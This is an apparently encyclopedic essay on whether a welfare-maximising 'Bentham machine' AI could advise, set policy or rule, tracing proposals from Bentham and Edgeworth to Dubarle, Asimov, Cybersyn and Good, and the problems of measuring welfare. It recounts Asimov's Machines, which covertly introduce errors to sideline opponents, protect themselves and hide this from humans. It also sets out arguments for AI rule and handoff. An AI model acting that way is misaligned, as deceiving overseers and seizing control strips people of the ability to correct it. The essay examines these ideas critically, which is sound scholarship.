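# Government by utilitarian calculation: could an AI that maximises welfare set policy or rule the world?

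## What a Bentham machine is, and the argument for building one

A Bentham machine is an imagined system that measures the welfare of everyone a decision affects, adds up the measurements, and selects the policy with the highest expected total. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The machine is named after Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English jurist and reformer who systematised utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. Bentham wrote his procedure for human legislators. Giving it to a machine raises the questions of whether the machine could carry it out and whether anyone should obey the answer.

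### A hospital and two sites

Suppose a county has money for one new hospital, which it could build in a town or in the valley to the north. The town has 80,000 residents and an old, crowded hospital. The valley has 20,000 residents, who live more than an hour from any emergency ward. The national government may or may not pay for a bridge that would cut the journey between town and valley to twenty minutes.

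The machine begins by predicting. Its world model, meaning its estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action, puts the chance of the bridge at one in four, whichever site the county picks. Next it assigns utilities. A utility is a number that stands for a person's welfare. (Economists also use the word for the strength of a person's preferences, which may come apart from welfare.) The machine estimates how much each resident would gain compared with having no new hospital, and the averages come out like this:

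| Outcome | Gain per town resident | Gain per valley resident | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town site, bridge | 2 | 8 | 320,000 |
| Town site, no bridge | 2 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Valley site, bridge | 1 | 10 | 280,000 |
| Valley site, no bridge | 0 | 10 | 200,000 |

It then weights each total by its probability. The town site gives 0.25 × 320,000 + 0.75 × 160,000 = 200,000. The valley site gives 0.25 × 280,000 + 0.75 × 200,000 = 220,000, so the machine chooses the valley.

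If each resident voted for the site that helped them more, the town site would win by four to one. The sum favours the other site because it includes how much each person has at stake, which a vote ignores. The result also depends on the forecast, since the town site would have the higher expected total if the chance of the bridge were greater than one in two.

In symbols, for a society of n people,

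W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, u₂ the second's, and so on. For a policy a that might lead to outcomes s₁, s₂ and others, the expected total is

E(W | a) = p(s₁ | a) × W(s₁) + p(s₂ | a) × W(s₂) + …

where p(s₁ | a) is the probability of the first outcome if the county adopts policy a. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the machine could equally well work out each person's prospects separately and add at the end.

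A maximiser is a system that always picks the option with the highest expected score, whether that option leads by one point or by 20,000. Nothing in this rule limits it to the two sites on the county's list. If a fleet of air ambulances scored higher than either hospital, it would buy the ambulances.

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into the single score W. Adding them with equal weight is one such rule, usually called "utilitarian" or "Benthamite". Another is the maximin rule, which depends only on the utility of the worst-off member of society. Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe both in *Aligned with Whom?* and explain why social welfare functions appeal to AI developers. Training an AI system already relies heavily on maximising a number, so a developer who wants a system to serve everyone seems to need only a different number. Korinek and Balwit warn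 that a bad welfare function will do social harm however good the intentions behind it.

### The parts of utilitarianism

Sen and Williams (1982), an economist and a philosopher who both criticise utilitarianism, divide it into three separate claims in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. The first, consequentialism, is that we should choose actions by the states of affairs they lead to. If the county promised the town a hospital ten years ago, for example, the promise counts only through the effects of keeping or breaking it. The second, welfarism, is that only the welfare of individuals makes one state of affairs better than another. The third, sum-ranking, is that we should compare states of affairs by adding up that welfare.

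Adding up welfare gives each person's welfare equal weight. John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, quotes Bentham's slogan "Each to count for one and none for more than one", and points out that counting everyone's welfare equally is different from wanting everyone to have equal welfare. If the largest total required a few very happy people and many miserable ones, that arrangement would count as best.

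These claims have a practical appeal for a designer because they limit the information the machine needs. Welfarism reduces a society of n people to n numbers, and addition reduces those to one. Sen and Williams regard this reduction as a drastic loss of information about persons.

Broome also separates direct utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, from rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow whichever rules would do the most good. A Bentham machine is a direct utilitarian, but it can still commit itself to keeping its word. Broome notes that direct utilitarians can apply their test to the act of adopting a rule. If nobody will lend to a government that reconsiders each repayment case by case, the machine may expect more total welfare from binding itself to repay.

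### Bentham's calculus

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham meant the theory for governments from the start. His "principle of utility" is to approve or disapprove of actions by their tendency to increase or diminish happiness, and he applied it to "every measure of government". He held that the community is a fictitious body whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". He used "utility" for the property in a thing that tends to produce happiness, whereas later writers use it for a number. He was also a hedonist, meaning he thought welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain.

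In his fourth chapter, *Value of a Lot of Pleasure or Pain, How to be Measured*, Bentham names seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain greater or less:

1. intensity, or how strong it is;
2. duration, or how long it lasts;
3. certainty, or how likely it is to come;
4. propinquity, or how soon it comes;
5. fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow it;
6. purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow it;
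7. extent, the number of people it reaches.

Bentham adds that fecundity and purity strictly belong to the act that produces the pleasure, not to the pleasure itself. To judge an act, the legislator takes one person, lists the pleasures and pains the act produces at first and those that come later, and works out the balance between pleasure and pain. The legislator repeats this for every person concerned, adds up the good balances and the bad ones separately, and compares the two totals.

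If the new hospital flew in emergency patients by helicopter at night, twenty patients a year would arrive sooner. For each of them, the flight has an even chance of sparing thirty days of pain at an intensity of 10, which is worth 10 × 30 × 0.5 = 150. An earlier recovery also leads to further pleasures worth 80 (fecundity) and some painful therapy worth −30 (impurity), so each patient's balance is +200. Five hundred neighbours would lose sleep. Over the year, each would suffer 2 units of annoyance at night and 3 of resulting tiredness in the mornings (the fecundity of the first pain), for a balance of −5. Multiplying each balance by the number of people affected (extent) gives 20 × 200 = 4,000 in favour of the flights and 500 × 5 = 2,500 against, a net gain of 1,500. Propinquity can be ignored here only because everything happens within the same year.

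These figures are all invented, and so is the method of multiplying them. Bentham supplies no unit of intensity, no rule for combining intensity with duration, and no rate at which distance in time reduces a pleasure's value. He does argue that people already reason this way, since the price of an estate depends on how long the owner will have it, how certain he is to get it, and how soon. But he concedes that nobody pricing an estate considers intensity, the hardest of the seven quantities to measure, because the intensity of the pleasures an estate brings depends on what each owner does with it.

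Bentham wrote that it is "not to be expected that this process should be strictly pursued" before every moral judgement or every legislative or judicial operation. He thought legislators should keep it in view, and that the closer they came to it, the more exact their reasoning would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) accordingly describes the calculus as a model of the ideal calculation, which neither individuals nor legislators could strictly follow. A fast enough machine might be able to follow it more closely. No clerk can draw up 100,000 separate accounts before the county picks a site, but a computer perhaps could, if it had the numbers to put in them.

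A machine also seems to offer an answer to a problem that troubled Bentham for much of his life, the self-interest of rulers. He spent years promoting the panopticon, a new design of prison, and the government's eventual refusal left him deeply suspicious of what he called "sinister interests", the private stakes that set powerful people against useful reforms. In a note of 1822 he recalled that Alexander Wedderburn, a law officer of the Crown, had called the principle of utility dangerous. Bentham agreed that it was dangerous to any government whose actual aim was the happiness of one man and a few junior partners. He added that Wedderburn could still have been Attorney General under a better government, but would not have been paid £15,000 a year.

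Broome argues that a utilitarian state needs officials who serve total wellbeing, but if people mostly pursue their own wellbeing, it is unclear why officials would do so. Bentham's remedy was annual elections, secret ballots and published debates. Supporters of a Bentham machine can suggest the more direct remedy of giving the officials' job to a machine, which would not gain personally from it.

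### Adviser, policymaker, ruler

How much of the job it should get is a further question, and much depends on keeping three possible roles apart.

When the machine is an adviser, it gives the valley site a score of 220,000 and the town site 200,000, and the county council decides. The councillors may still pick the town because they promised to or because they distrust the forecast.

As a delegated policymaker, the machine makes decisions in a limited area, such as hospital sites or tax rates, and they take effect unless the legislature overrules them. Korinek and Balwit stress that delegation is beneficial only if the delegate has enough discretion to use its greater ability or knowledge. The same discretion causes harm when the delegate's goals differ from those of the people who appointed it.

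As the ruler of a world order, the machine would set policy in every field and every country, with no body above it. Sen and Williams think utilitarianism inherently tends towards such a ruler, because a criterion for public action has to assume "some supreme body" that chooses for society as a whole, and they doubt that there should be one. Utilitarians can reply, as Sen and Williams acknowledge, that total welfare may be higher with many separate centres of decision, in which case a good Bentham machine might refuse to rule. If it does rule, the risk Korinek and Balwit identify is that even a perfectly altruistic operator becomes a dictator if it misreads what society wants or fails to notice that society has changed its mind. The danger is greatest where no democratic process can correct the mistake.

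People now argue seriously about something close to the larger roles. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by Matthew Adelstein under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, argues that humans should pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that hosted him as a visiting scholar, Adelstein discussed the political forms this might take, from elected AI representatives to a handoff that nobody formally decides on, as humans gradually lose influence. Unlike a Bentham machine, whose goal is fixed in advance, the AIs he wants would change their values as they reflect on moral philosophy.

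AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, instead treats such proposals as a threat to human survival. It also claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards utilitarianism, but the evidence for this is thin. It consists mostly of personal ties between company staff and the effective altruism movement, which the commentary describes as aligned with utilitarianism, and one researcher's estimates of opinion among AI professionals.

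### The argument in six premises

The case for the strongest role, written out in full, has six premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine can measure each person's welfare on a scale that shows the size of gains and losses as well as their order. People already talk as if such a scale existed when they say that a bereavement hurt far more than losing a job, and the "hedonimeter" that the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined would only make the talk exact.
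2. It can compare one person's welfare with another's and add them together. Parents and doctors seem to do a rough version of this whenever they decide who needs help more.
3. It can find the policy with the highest expected total, or at least come closer than human governments do. Governments already forecast traffic, epidemics and tax receipts, and a system with more data and more patience ought to do it better.
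4. Nothing but the total matters in choosing between policies. If everyone's welfare counts equally, it is hard to explain to people why they should put up with less of it than they could have had, although critics reply that persons are separate and one person's gain does not make good another's loss.
5. A machine that correctly calculates the best policy has a right to rule. Passengers do not vote on how to land the aeroplane, and government can look like another task for whoever does it best.
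6. A machine powerful enough to rule would stay true to its purpose. Bentham traced misrule to the private interests of rulers, and a machine built only to promote the general welfare would appear to have none.
7. Therefore people ought to build a Bentham machine and let it rule.

The weaker roles need less. An adviser needs only rough measurement, addition and prediction, because councillors who care about promises or rights can weigh those against the number it gives them. A delegated policymaker gets its authority from the legislature, so it needs no independent right to rule, and the legislature may be able to take the job back if the machine drifts from its purpose. Refuting the machine's right to rule would therefore still leave room for using it as an adviser, but if nobody can measure or add welfare even roughly, its advice would have no basis.

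## Machines proposed for measuring and computing the social good, 1784 to 1986

In 1784, five years before Bentham published his *Introduction*, the Anglo-Irish novelist Maria Edgeworth wrote "The Mental Thermometer", a piece about a fictional device that registers how much pleasure or pain a person feels. Such a device might have supplied readings of intensity, for which Bentham's calculus had no unit. Edgeworth gave no design for it or method of adding different people's readings together, and she gave government no role in using it.

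The economist John Weymark, who has documented these early devices, also records that Bentham wrote about a "moral thermometer" in 1802. Bentham wanted legislation to rest on knowledge of people's feelings, and his thermometer would have shown legislators every degree of happiness and suffering, which they would then have added up themselves. Nobody built either thermometer. Bentham thought a perfect instrument of this kind was out of reach but worth keeping in view, and he thought the same of the calculus.

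### The hedonimeter

Maria Edgeworth's nephew, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), turned the idea into mathematics. He imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that would continuously register the height of one person's pleasure. As the index rose and fell, it would trace a curve on a moving photographic plate. The person's happiness between two moments, t₁ and t₂, would be the area between that curve and the zero line:

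H = ∫ p(t) dt, taken from t₁ to t₂

where p(t) is the height of pleasure at time t. Four hours at a height of 3 followed by one hour at −2 would give 12 − 2 = 10, the same as a single hour at 10.

Edgeworth's unit of intensity was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated all such increases as equal, and called this a first principle "incapable of proof". He compared it with the rule in probability theory that cases we cannot tell apart are equally likely. He extended the measure from one person to many by ruling that anyone who feels one unit of intensity for one unit of time should "count for one".

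This leaves Edgeworth with three quantities, intensity, time and the number of people, where Bentham had seven. He omits Bentham's propinquity because his units count the same however distant they are in time. Edgeworth thought time and number were easy to measure, with a clock and a census, and intensity was hard. "We cannot count the golden sands of life," he wrote, but we can often see that there is more pleasure in one place than in another, and he thought that was enough.

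It was enough for him because he believed mathematics could yield conclusions from looser information, such as the fact that each extra pound brings less pleasure than the last. His theory, which he called "exact utilitarianism", aimed for the greatest possible total of pleasure, summed over all time and all sentient beings. He used it to ask how society should share out its means.

Suppose two households have 100 sacks of coal between them for the winter. The first gets 2√m units of pleasure from m sacks, and the second gets √m. Total pleasure is greatest when one more sack would add the same amount in either household, which happens when the first has 80 sacks and the second has 20. The first then gets 17.9 units of pleasure and the second gets 4.5, for a total of 22.4, compared with 21.2 from an equal split. In Edgeworth's words, those "more capable of pleasure shall take more means, more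 happiness".

Edgeworth introduced the problem with engines that turn fuel into energy, and asked whether the more efficient engine should always get more fuel. It should not if "more efficient" means only that it yields more energy from the same amount of fuel. Suppose the first household is now a cheerful one that gets 12 + √m happiness from m sacks, and the second gets 2√m. The cheerful household is happier at every level of supply up to 100 sacks, but an extra sack does it only half as much good as it would do the other household at the same supply, so the other household should get the larger share. Edgeworth therefore defined a person as having a greater capacity for happiness if they get more pleasure both from the same means and from each addition to them.

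He then applied the definition to Victorian society. Some classes, he suggested, feel more of the pleasures of imagination and sympathy and less of the pain of fatigue, and he used this to justify the higher pay of what he called the aristocracy of skill and talent. He defended the privileges of men in the same way, by their supposedly greater capacity for the happiness of action and thought. Women's supposedly finer sense of beauty entitled them to certain luxuries and attentions. (Philosophers later pushed the same logic to the "utility monster", a being so good at enjoying resources that it should get all of them.)

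Edgeworth had no hedonimeter, and his figures for capacity were the opinions of his own class and sex. He acknowledged that he was taking account of existing opinions about women whether or not they were true. His derivation is sound. If people differ in capacity as he defined it, an equal division does not maximise the sum. He described this result as abstract and perhaps only negative, since it removes a presumption in favour of equality without showing who should get more. His mistake was to settle that question with prejudice, which a real instrument might have contradicted.

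Edgeworth had a modest role in mind for his principle, as a guide for arbitrators. He argued that bargaining often has no determinate outcome, for instance between a trade union and an employer or in negotiations over a political settlement. An arbitrator then needs some basis for choosing, and Edgeworth proposed the greatest total utility of everyone concerned. He conceded that this could give only a general direction.

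### Dubarle's machine for governing

For the next sixty years, no machine could do the calculation. Electronic computers became a candidate in the 1940s, and on 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* published an article about a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. Its author, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who wrote on science for the newspaper, was reviewing *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to automation, reprints the article in full.

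Dubarle started from machines that already worked or seemed close to working. An anti-aircraft predictor estimates where a pilot who knows he is under fire will probably be a moment later, and a chess machine could find the best move within limits. He asked why a machine could not also collect information on production and markets, combine it with what is known of average human psychology, and work out the most likely course of events under each measure the government might take. He could even conceive of a machine that covered every political decision, perhaps under a single world government. Such a machine might make up for the failings of politicians, he thought, though he did not know whether that would be "for good or ill".

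He described politics as a game in the sense of the mathematician John von Neumann's game theory, in which each player's results depend on the others' choices. The machine would make the state the shrewdest player in every part of the game and the only overall coordinator. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need violence to impose that choice.

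Dubarle thought the machine was still some way off. He saw the volume of information as one obstacle and the instability of prediction as a worse one. The rules of human affairs, unlike the fixed rules of chess, are incomplete and change as people react to each result, sometimes very quickly. His example was the Gallup poll's failure, only weeks earlier, to predict President Truman's re-election.

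He could see only two ways to make people predictable enough. Either most players would have to be unaware enough of the game for skilled players to exploit them, or they would have to willingly hand control of the game to a few leaders for the sake of stability. He therefore feared an enormous world city in which deliberate injustice was the only possible condition of the "statistical happiness of the masses". He thought any clear-sighted person would find it worse than hell. He recommended that the teams working on cybernetics add some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

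Dubarle left unclear what this machine would maximise. He described a state that wins, and mentioned the population's happiness only as an average that the winner might produce. He was therefore asking mainly whether anyone could predict and steer a society. His argument about instability still applies to a machine built to benefit people, because its forecasts would also fail if people changed their behaviour on hearing them.

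Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, that he feared the people who might use the machine, which was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. A group could use such machines to increase its power over everyone else, or politicians could govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought the machine's great weakness was that it could not yet take into account the vast range of probability in human life, so it could dominate only a society in which individuals hardly differed from one another.

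That reassurance depended on how crude the machines of 1950 were, but the warning about their owners did not. Wiener also warned that a machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, so people should examine the principles it acts on before letting it decide anything. He added that a machine that can learn will not necessarily make the decisions they would have made.

By 1980 "machines for governing" could mean something as ordinary as government databases. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, used the phrase this way in another *Le Monde* article that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint. He said the databases held an average of two hundred files on each French person. He thought such machines made their owners more efficient but not wiser, since people still chose the questions.

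### Asimov's Machines

In 1950, the year of Wiener's reply, Isaac Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which machine government succeeds. Four computers, called the Machines, plan the world economy in the mid-twenty-first century. They take in economic data from every region and compute what each should produce. Officially they only advise, and human executives carry out the instructions. War, unemployment and shortages have disappeared.

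Then small errors appear. One firm has produced too much steel, and a canal in Mexico is behind schedule. The head of the world government suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are ignoring the Machines' instructions on purpose. Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, tells him that their disobedience makes no difference, because the Machines predict it and allow for it in their next answer. The Machines make the errors deliberately, and each one slightly damages the career of someone in the movement, which keeps power away from people who might destroy the Machines.

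Calvin explains that the Machines have extended the rule built into every robot, never to harm a human being, to cover humanity as a whole. They judge that humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they protect themselves first. They also hide what they are doing, because people would be unhappy to learn that humans had lost control. Nobody can check the Machines' reasoning, and Calvin accepts that humans no longer know what their own good is. The head of government finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

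Asimov's story is not evidence about real computers, but he worked out a consequence that was missing from the earlier proposals. An adviser that predicts how people will respond to its advice can steer them without formal power, even if they are free to refuse the advice, as the executives in the story are.

### Happiness by dial in Chile

In the early 1970s, hardware was built in Chile for something closer to Bentham's thermometer. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, was working for Salvador Allende's socialist government. Alongside a better-known project for managing industry, he proposed Project Cyberfolk, a plan to track the whole nation's happiness as the government made decisions.

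Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, describes the plan in a passage quoted in The Nation's *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data*. Beer built an "algedonic meter", named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Citizens at home would move a pointer on a dial that ran from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss. The meters would send signals over the existing television networks, and the combined reading would give total national happiness at any moment. According to the longer version of the passage in P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, the meter would record only raw reactions of pleasure or pain, to show whether policies were working. Unlike an opinion poll, it would not ask people about particular policies.

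The government would have acted on the reading, and citizens would have had a fast way to complain. But only prototype meters were tested, on small groups of people, and no national network existed. It is doubtful that the total would have meant anything. Two people can both turn the pointer to "bliss" while feeling different amounts of pleasure, and an opponent of the government has a reason to turn it to misery whatever he feels. Because people could set the pointer wherever they liked, Beer's meter was closer to a vote than to Edgeworth's hedonimeter, which would have measured pleasure directly.

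Project Cybersyn measured industrial production. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) describes four parts: a network of telex machines, software that looked for anomalies in economic data and predicted future behaviour, an economic simulator, and an operations room with screens controlled from the chair armrests. The software tracked indicators such as raw material supplies and absences from work. By January 1973 Beer's team had working prototypes of everything except the simulator, the part that would have been most like a Bentham machine's world model. The system did not compute total welfare or choose policy, and people in the factories and ministries were supposed to make the decisions.

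This was partly Allende's doing. By Beer's account, the president insisted that the system be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Beer had reserved the top position in his model of an organisation for the president, but when he reached it in his explanation, Allende said, "At last, the people." Medina warns that the details of this meeting come mostly from Beer's recollections, although his interpreter confirmed them.

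The network's only serious test came in October 1972, when forty thousand truck owners went on strike against the government and cut off supplies of food and fuel. Beer estimated that command centres exchanged about two thousand messages a day over the telex machines. People inside and outside the project told Medina that this helped the government survive until the strike ended on 2 November. If they were right, the network helped by letting officials communicate quickly, and no computer made decisions for them.

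In January 1973, the *Observer* claimed under the headline "Chile Run by Computer" that a system designed to control an entire economy was secretly in operation. Medina calls this claim untrue. The military coup of September 1973 ended the work, and soldiers abandoned or destroyed what the team had made.

### Good's ethical machine

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines. In *Ethical machines* (1986), he described a computer that would read what people have written about morality, infer one or more consistent systems of ethics from it, and deduce what those systems imply in practice. He thought the ability of a very intelligent machine to do this was one reason not to fear it.

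Good thought Asimov's laws for robots were a reasonable start but too crude for questions of quantity. A health service cannot use a rule against letting anyone come to harm to decide how to divide its budget between two wards when patients will die in both. Good proposed a Bayesian form of utilitarianism, in which the machine would maximise expected utility and revise its probabilities as evidence arrived.

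Good noted that the machine would still have to estimate how one person's utility compares with another's, and assign weights to the interests of future generations and of non-human organisms. He thought people could build it without first solving all these problems, because it could extract principles from human behaviour and moral argument.

This seems too hopeful. The books that the machine would study disagree about these questions, and many of their authors reject utilitarianism. If the machine inferred several consistent systems, someone would have to choose between them, and even a single system might not be utilitarian. Good's nearer examples, giving medical advice and retrieving legal information, avoid much of the difficulty because a doctor or lawyer can still reject the answer. Nobody built the machine that Good proposed.

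### The premises they relied on

None of these proposals defended all six premises of the argument for a Bentham machine.

| Proposal | Premises assumed | Premises doubted or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Mental thermometer | Measurement | The others do not arise |
| Moral thermometer | Addition; only the total matters | Measurement, except as an ideal |
| Hedonimeter | Measurement in principle; addition; only the total matters | Finding the best policy in detail |
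| Machine à gouverner | Finding the best policy, in principle | Whether average happiness could excuse injustice; the purposes of those in control |
| Asimov's Machines | Measurement and addition, implicitly; finding the best policy; staying true to purpose | The right to rule, on which the characters disagree |
| Project Cyberfolk | Measurement; addition | Finding the best policy, which stayed with the government |
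| Good's ethical machine | Finding the best policy; staying true to purpose | Comparing one person's utility with another's |

All these proposals assume that an instrument or a computer could observe the condition of a society from outside. The thermometers, the hedonimeter and Beer's dial would measure feelings and leave the choice of policy to people. Dubarle's and Asimov's machines would choose policies, but nobody explains how they would measure feelings. Good wanted one machine to measure feelings and choose policies. He listed the comparison of one person's utility with another's as an unsolved problem, though Edgeworth had settled it by counting every noticeable unit of pleasure equally.

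## Can welfare be measured?

Edgeworth and Beer set out to measure feelings, but welfare may be something else. The builders of a real Bentham machine would need to decide what welfare is before they could tell whether an instrument measures it. Philosophers have mostly defended one of three views: that welfare is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having the things on some list of goods.

### What the instrument would have to detect

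Bentham held the first view, hedonism. It suits a designer because a pleasure happens at a definite time in one person's mind, so there is at least something to measure. The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the "experience machine". Suppose scientists could stimulate your brain to give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank for life, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they are doing them. A government that maximised pleasure should plug everyone in if it could maintain the machines.

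A hedonist can answer that Nozick's readers already have lives, and may refuse the machine out of distrust or attachment to those lives. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine learning that they had always been in such a machine, and whether they would leave. Close to half of those who were told nothing good or bad about their real life chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, far more of them should have left. Hedonists can add that people want many things besides their own welfare, so refusing the machine may show a love of truth without showing that truth makes a life go better. But about half of that group wanted to leave, and a hedonist has to say that leaving would benefit them only if reality were more pleasant.

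If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, the problem with the tank is that you want to write the novel and in the tank you do not write it. Economists also like this view because they can observe choices. Its main difficulty is adaptive preferences, since people who have little often come to want little. Jon Elster, in an essay that Sen and Williams included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, compared them to the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman whose family kept her out of school may have no wish for an education, and a valley resident who has never lived near a doctor may feel no need of one. A machine that counted satisfied preferences would record little gain from helping either of them, and the gain would be smaller the more deprivation had shaped their wishes.

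John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist who wrote in the same volume, proposed counting only "true" preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with great care. The woman might well want schooling if she had seen what it did for her cousins. This seems to be the best reply, but it loses the theory's practical advantage, since nobody can observe what a person would choose if she were better informed. Also, not every adapted preference needs correcting. A climber who loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess has adapted too, and most people would say that he has done well.

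The remaining view is that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. This view fits the expected judgement about both the tank and the woman without schooling, and several items on the usual lists are easy to count. But to give the machine one number per person, someone must decide how much friendship is worth a year of health, and no instrument can measure that. If the designers ask the public, they are measuring preferences again.

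### Order, differences and a true zero

Measurement theorists classify scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. Suppose a valley resident's welfare is 4 with no new hospital, 12 with a hospital in the town, which she can reach by the bridge, and 14 with a hospital in the valley.

| Scale | Numbers that would do equally well | What they tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 1, 2, 3 | The valley hospital is best for her and no hospital is worst |
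| Interval | 108, 124, 128 | Also that the first step up is four times as large as the second |
| Ratio | 40, 120, 140 | Also that she is three times as well off with the town hospital as with none |

Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Length is on a ratio scale, because zero means no length in every unit. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal.

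Ordinal numbers are not enough for the utilitarian sum. If one policy leaves two people at levels 4 and 1 and another leaves both at 3, the second has the higher total, 6 to 5. Relabelling the top level as 10 preserves the order of the levels but gives the first policy the higher total, 11 to 6. An interval scale is enough when the same people exist whatever the government does, because adding 100 to all of one person's levels adds 100 to both totals and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. The unit must also be the same size for everyone, which is a separate problem. A true zero is needed only when policies change how many people there are.

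### Utility from gambles

In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get an interval scale out of nothing but choices. Give the resident's best outcome, the valley hospital, a utility of 1 and her worst, no hospital, a utility of 0. Then offer her the town hospital and bridge for certain, or a gamble with probability p of the valley hospital and otherwise no hospital. Raise p until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at 0.8, the town hospital has a utility of

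0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

and the step from nothing to the town hospital is four times the step from there to the valley one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for any number of outcomes if a person's preferences meet three conditions. She must rank all gambles consistently. If two gambles share a part, replacing it with the same thing in both must not change which she prefers. And for any outcome between two others, some gamble between the better and the worse must be exactly as good to her. Her choices then maximise the expected value of a utility function u, and the only other functions that represent her preferences in this way have the form a × u + b, with a positive. Utility here stands for the strength of her preferences.

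Critics deny that this number also measures her welfare. Suppose the town hospital would bring her halfway from her worst outcome to her best, but she hates taking risks and will gamble on the valley hospital only if her chance of winning is at least 0.8. The procedure then gives the town hospital 0.8, although her welfare there would be 0.5. Her choices alone don't show whether she would gain a lot from the town hospital or strongly dislikes risk. Choices may also reflect concern for others. A father who takes a dangerous job to pay for his children's schooling reveals something about what he values, but perhaps not about how well his own life will go.

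Harsanyi defended using these numbers by arguing that people take bigger risks for things that matter more to them. That is surely true in general, and it makes people's choices between gambles useful evidence. But it does not show that the numbers are exact. To check them, we would need a way to measure the resident's welfare that does not involve risk.

### Time in place of chance

In *Measuring the hedonimeter*, Skyrms and Narens (2019) develop a measure, at least for pleasure. They use duration where von Neumann and Morgenstern use probability. An hour with forty minutes at one intensity of pleasure and twenty at another is like a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second. Suppose a man judges an hour of radio to be exactly as good as forty minutes of music followed by twenty minutes of silence. The pleasure of radio is then two-thirds of the way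 up from silence to music. So far, this method gives only an interval scale.

Letting episodes vary in length makes it possible to say how many times as pleasant one experience is as another. When one episode follows another, their values add up, like the lengths of rods laid end to end. An episode that lasts no time has no value, which fixes the zero. An intensity is at zero if prolonging it makes an episode neither better nor worse. Pleasures lie above that point and pains below it. If extra silence makes no difference to the man, silence is at zero, and forty minutes of music are worth an hour of radio. Music is then one and a half times as pleasant as radio, whatever unit we use.

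The method assumes that the order of the parts does not matter. Eating dessert before the main course can seem to make a meal worse, but Skyrms and Narens point out that a Benthamite can reply that changing the order changes how much pleasure each course gives. They concede that some of their other assumptions are psychologically questionable, including the assumption that enough of a mild pleasure will always outweigh a short intense one.

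Memory causes a further difficulty. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. Another trial added thirty seconds in which the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Most volunteers then chose to repeat the longer trial. On Skyrms and Narens's scale the longer trial has to be worse, since it contains all the pain of the shorter one and some more. A hedonist can say that the volunteers misremembered, but then it is unclear whose judgement the method should use, because people compare whole episodes only after they are over, when they rely on memory.

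Even if the judgements were perfect, each person's unit would be arbitrary. Skyrms and Narens show with a small example that the choice of unit can change how the totals compare. Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, and Paul gets 2 and 3, so the totals are equal. If we multiply Peter's numbers by 100, as the theory permits, A wins by 502 to 403. If we multiply Peter's and Paul's numbers together instead of adding them, B wins with either unit, by 12 to 10 or by 1,200 to 1,000. Skyrms and Narens therefore recommend the product, but they find no sensible rule for a group in which some people are in net pleasure and others in net pain, as is the case in any real country.

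### Answers to survey questions

To measure the welfare of large populations, researchers usually ask people to rate their happiness or satisfaction on a numerical scale, rather than using gambles or timed pleasures. They then average the answers, treating the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this method is unreliable even for finding out which of two groups is happier.

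Suppose that everyone in the town calls themselves "pretty happy", while in the valley 40% are "very happy" and 60% "not too happy". If "very happy" scores 2, "pretty happy" 1 and "not too happy" 0, the town averages 1 and the valley 0.8. If "very happy" is worth 4 instead, the valley leads by 1.6 to 1. The answers don't show which scoring is right. A common remedy is to assume that happiness within each group follows a bell curve, but Bond and Lang prove that unless the curves have exactly the same spread, stretching one end of the scale will reverse the ranking.

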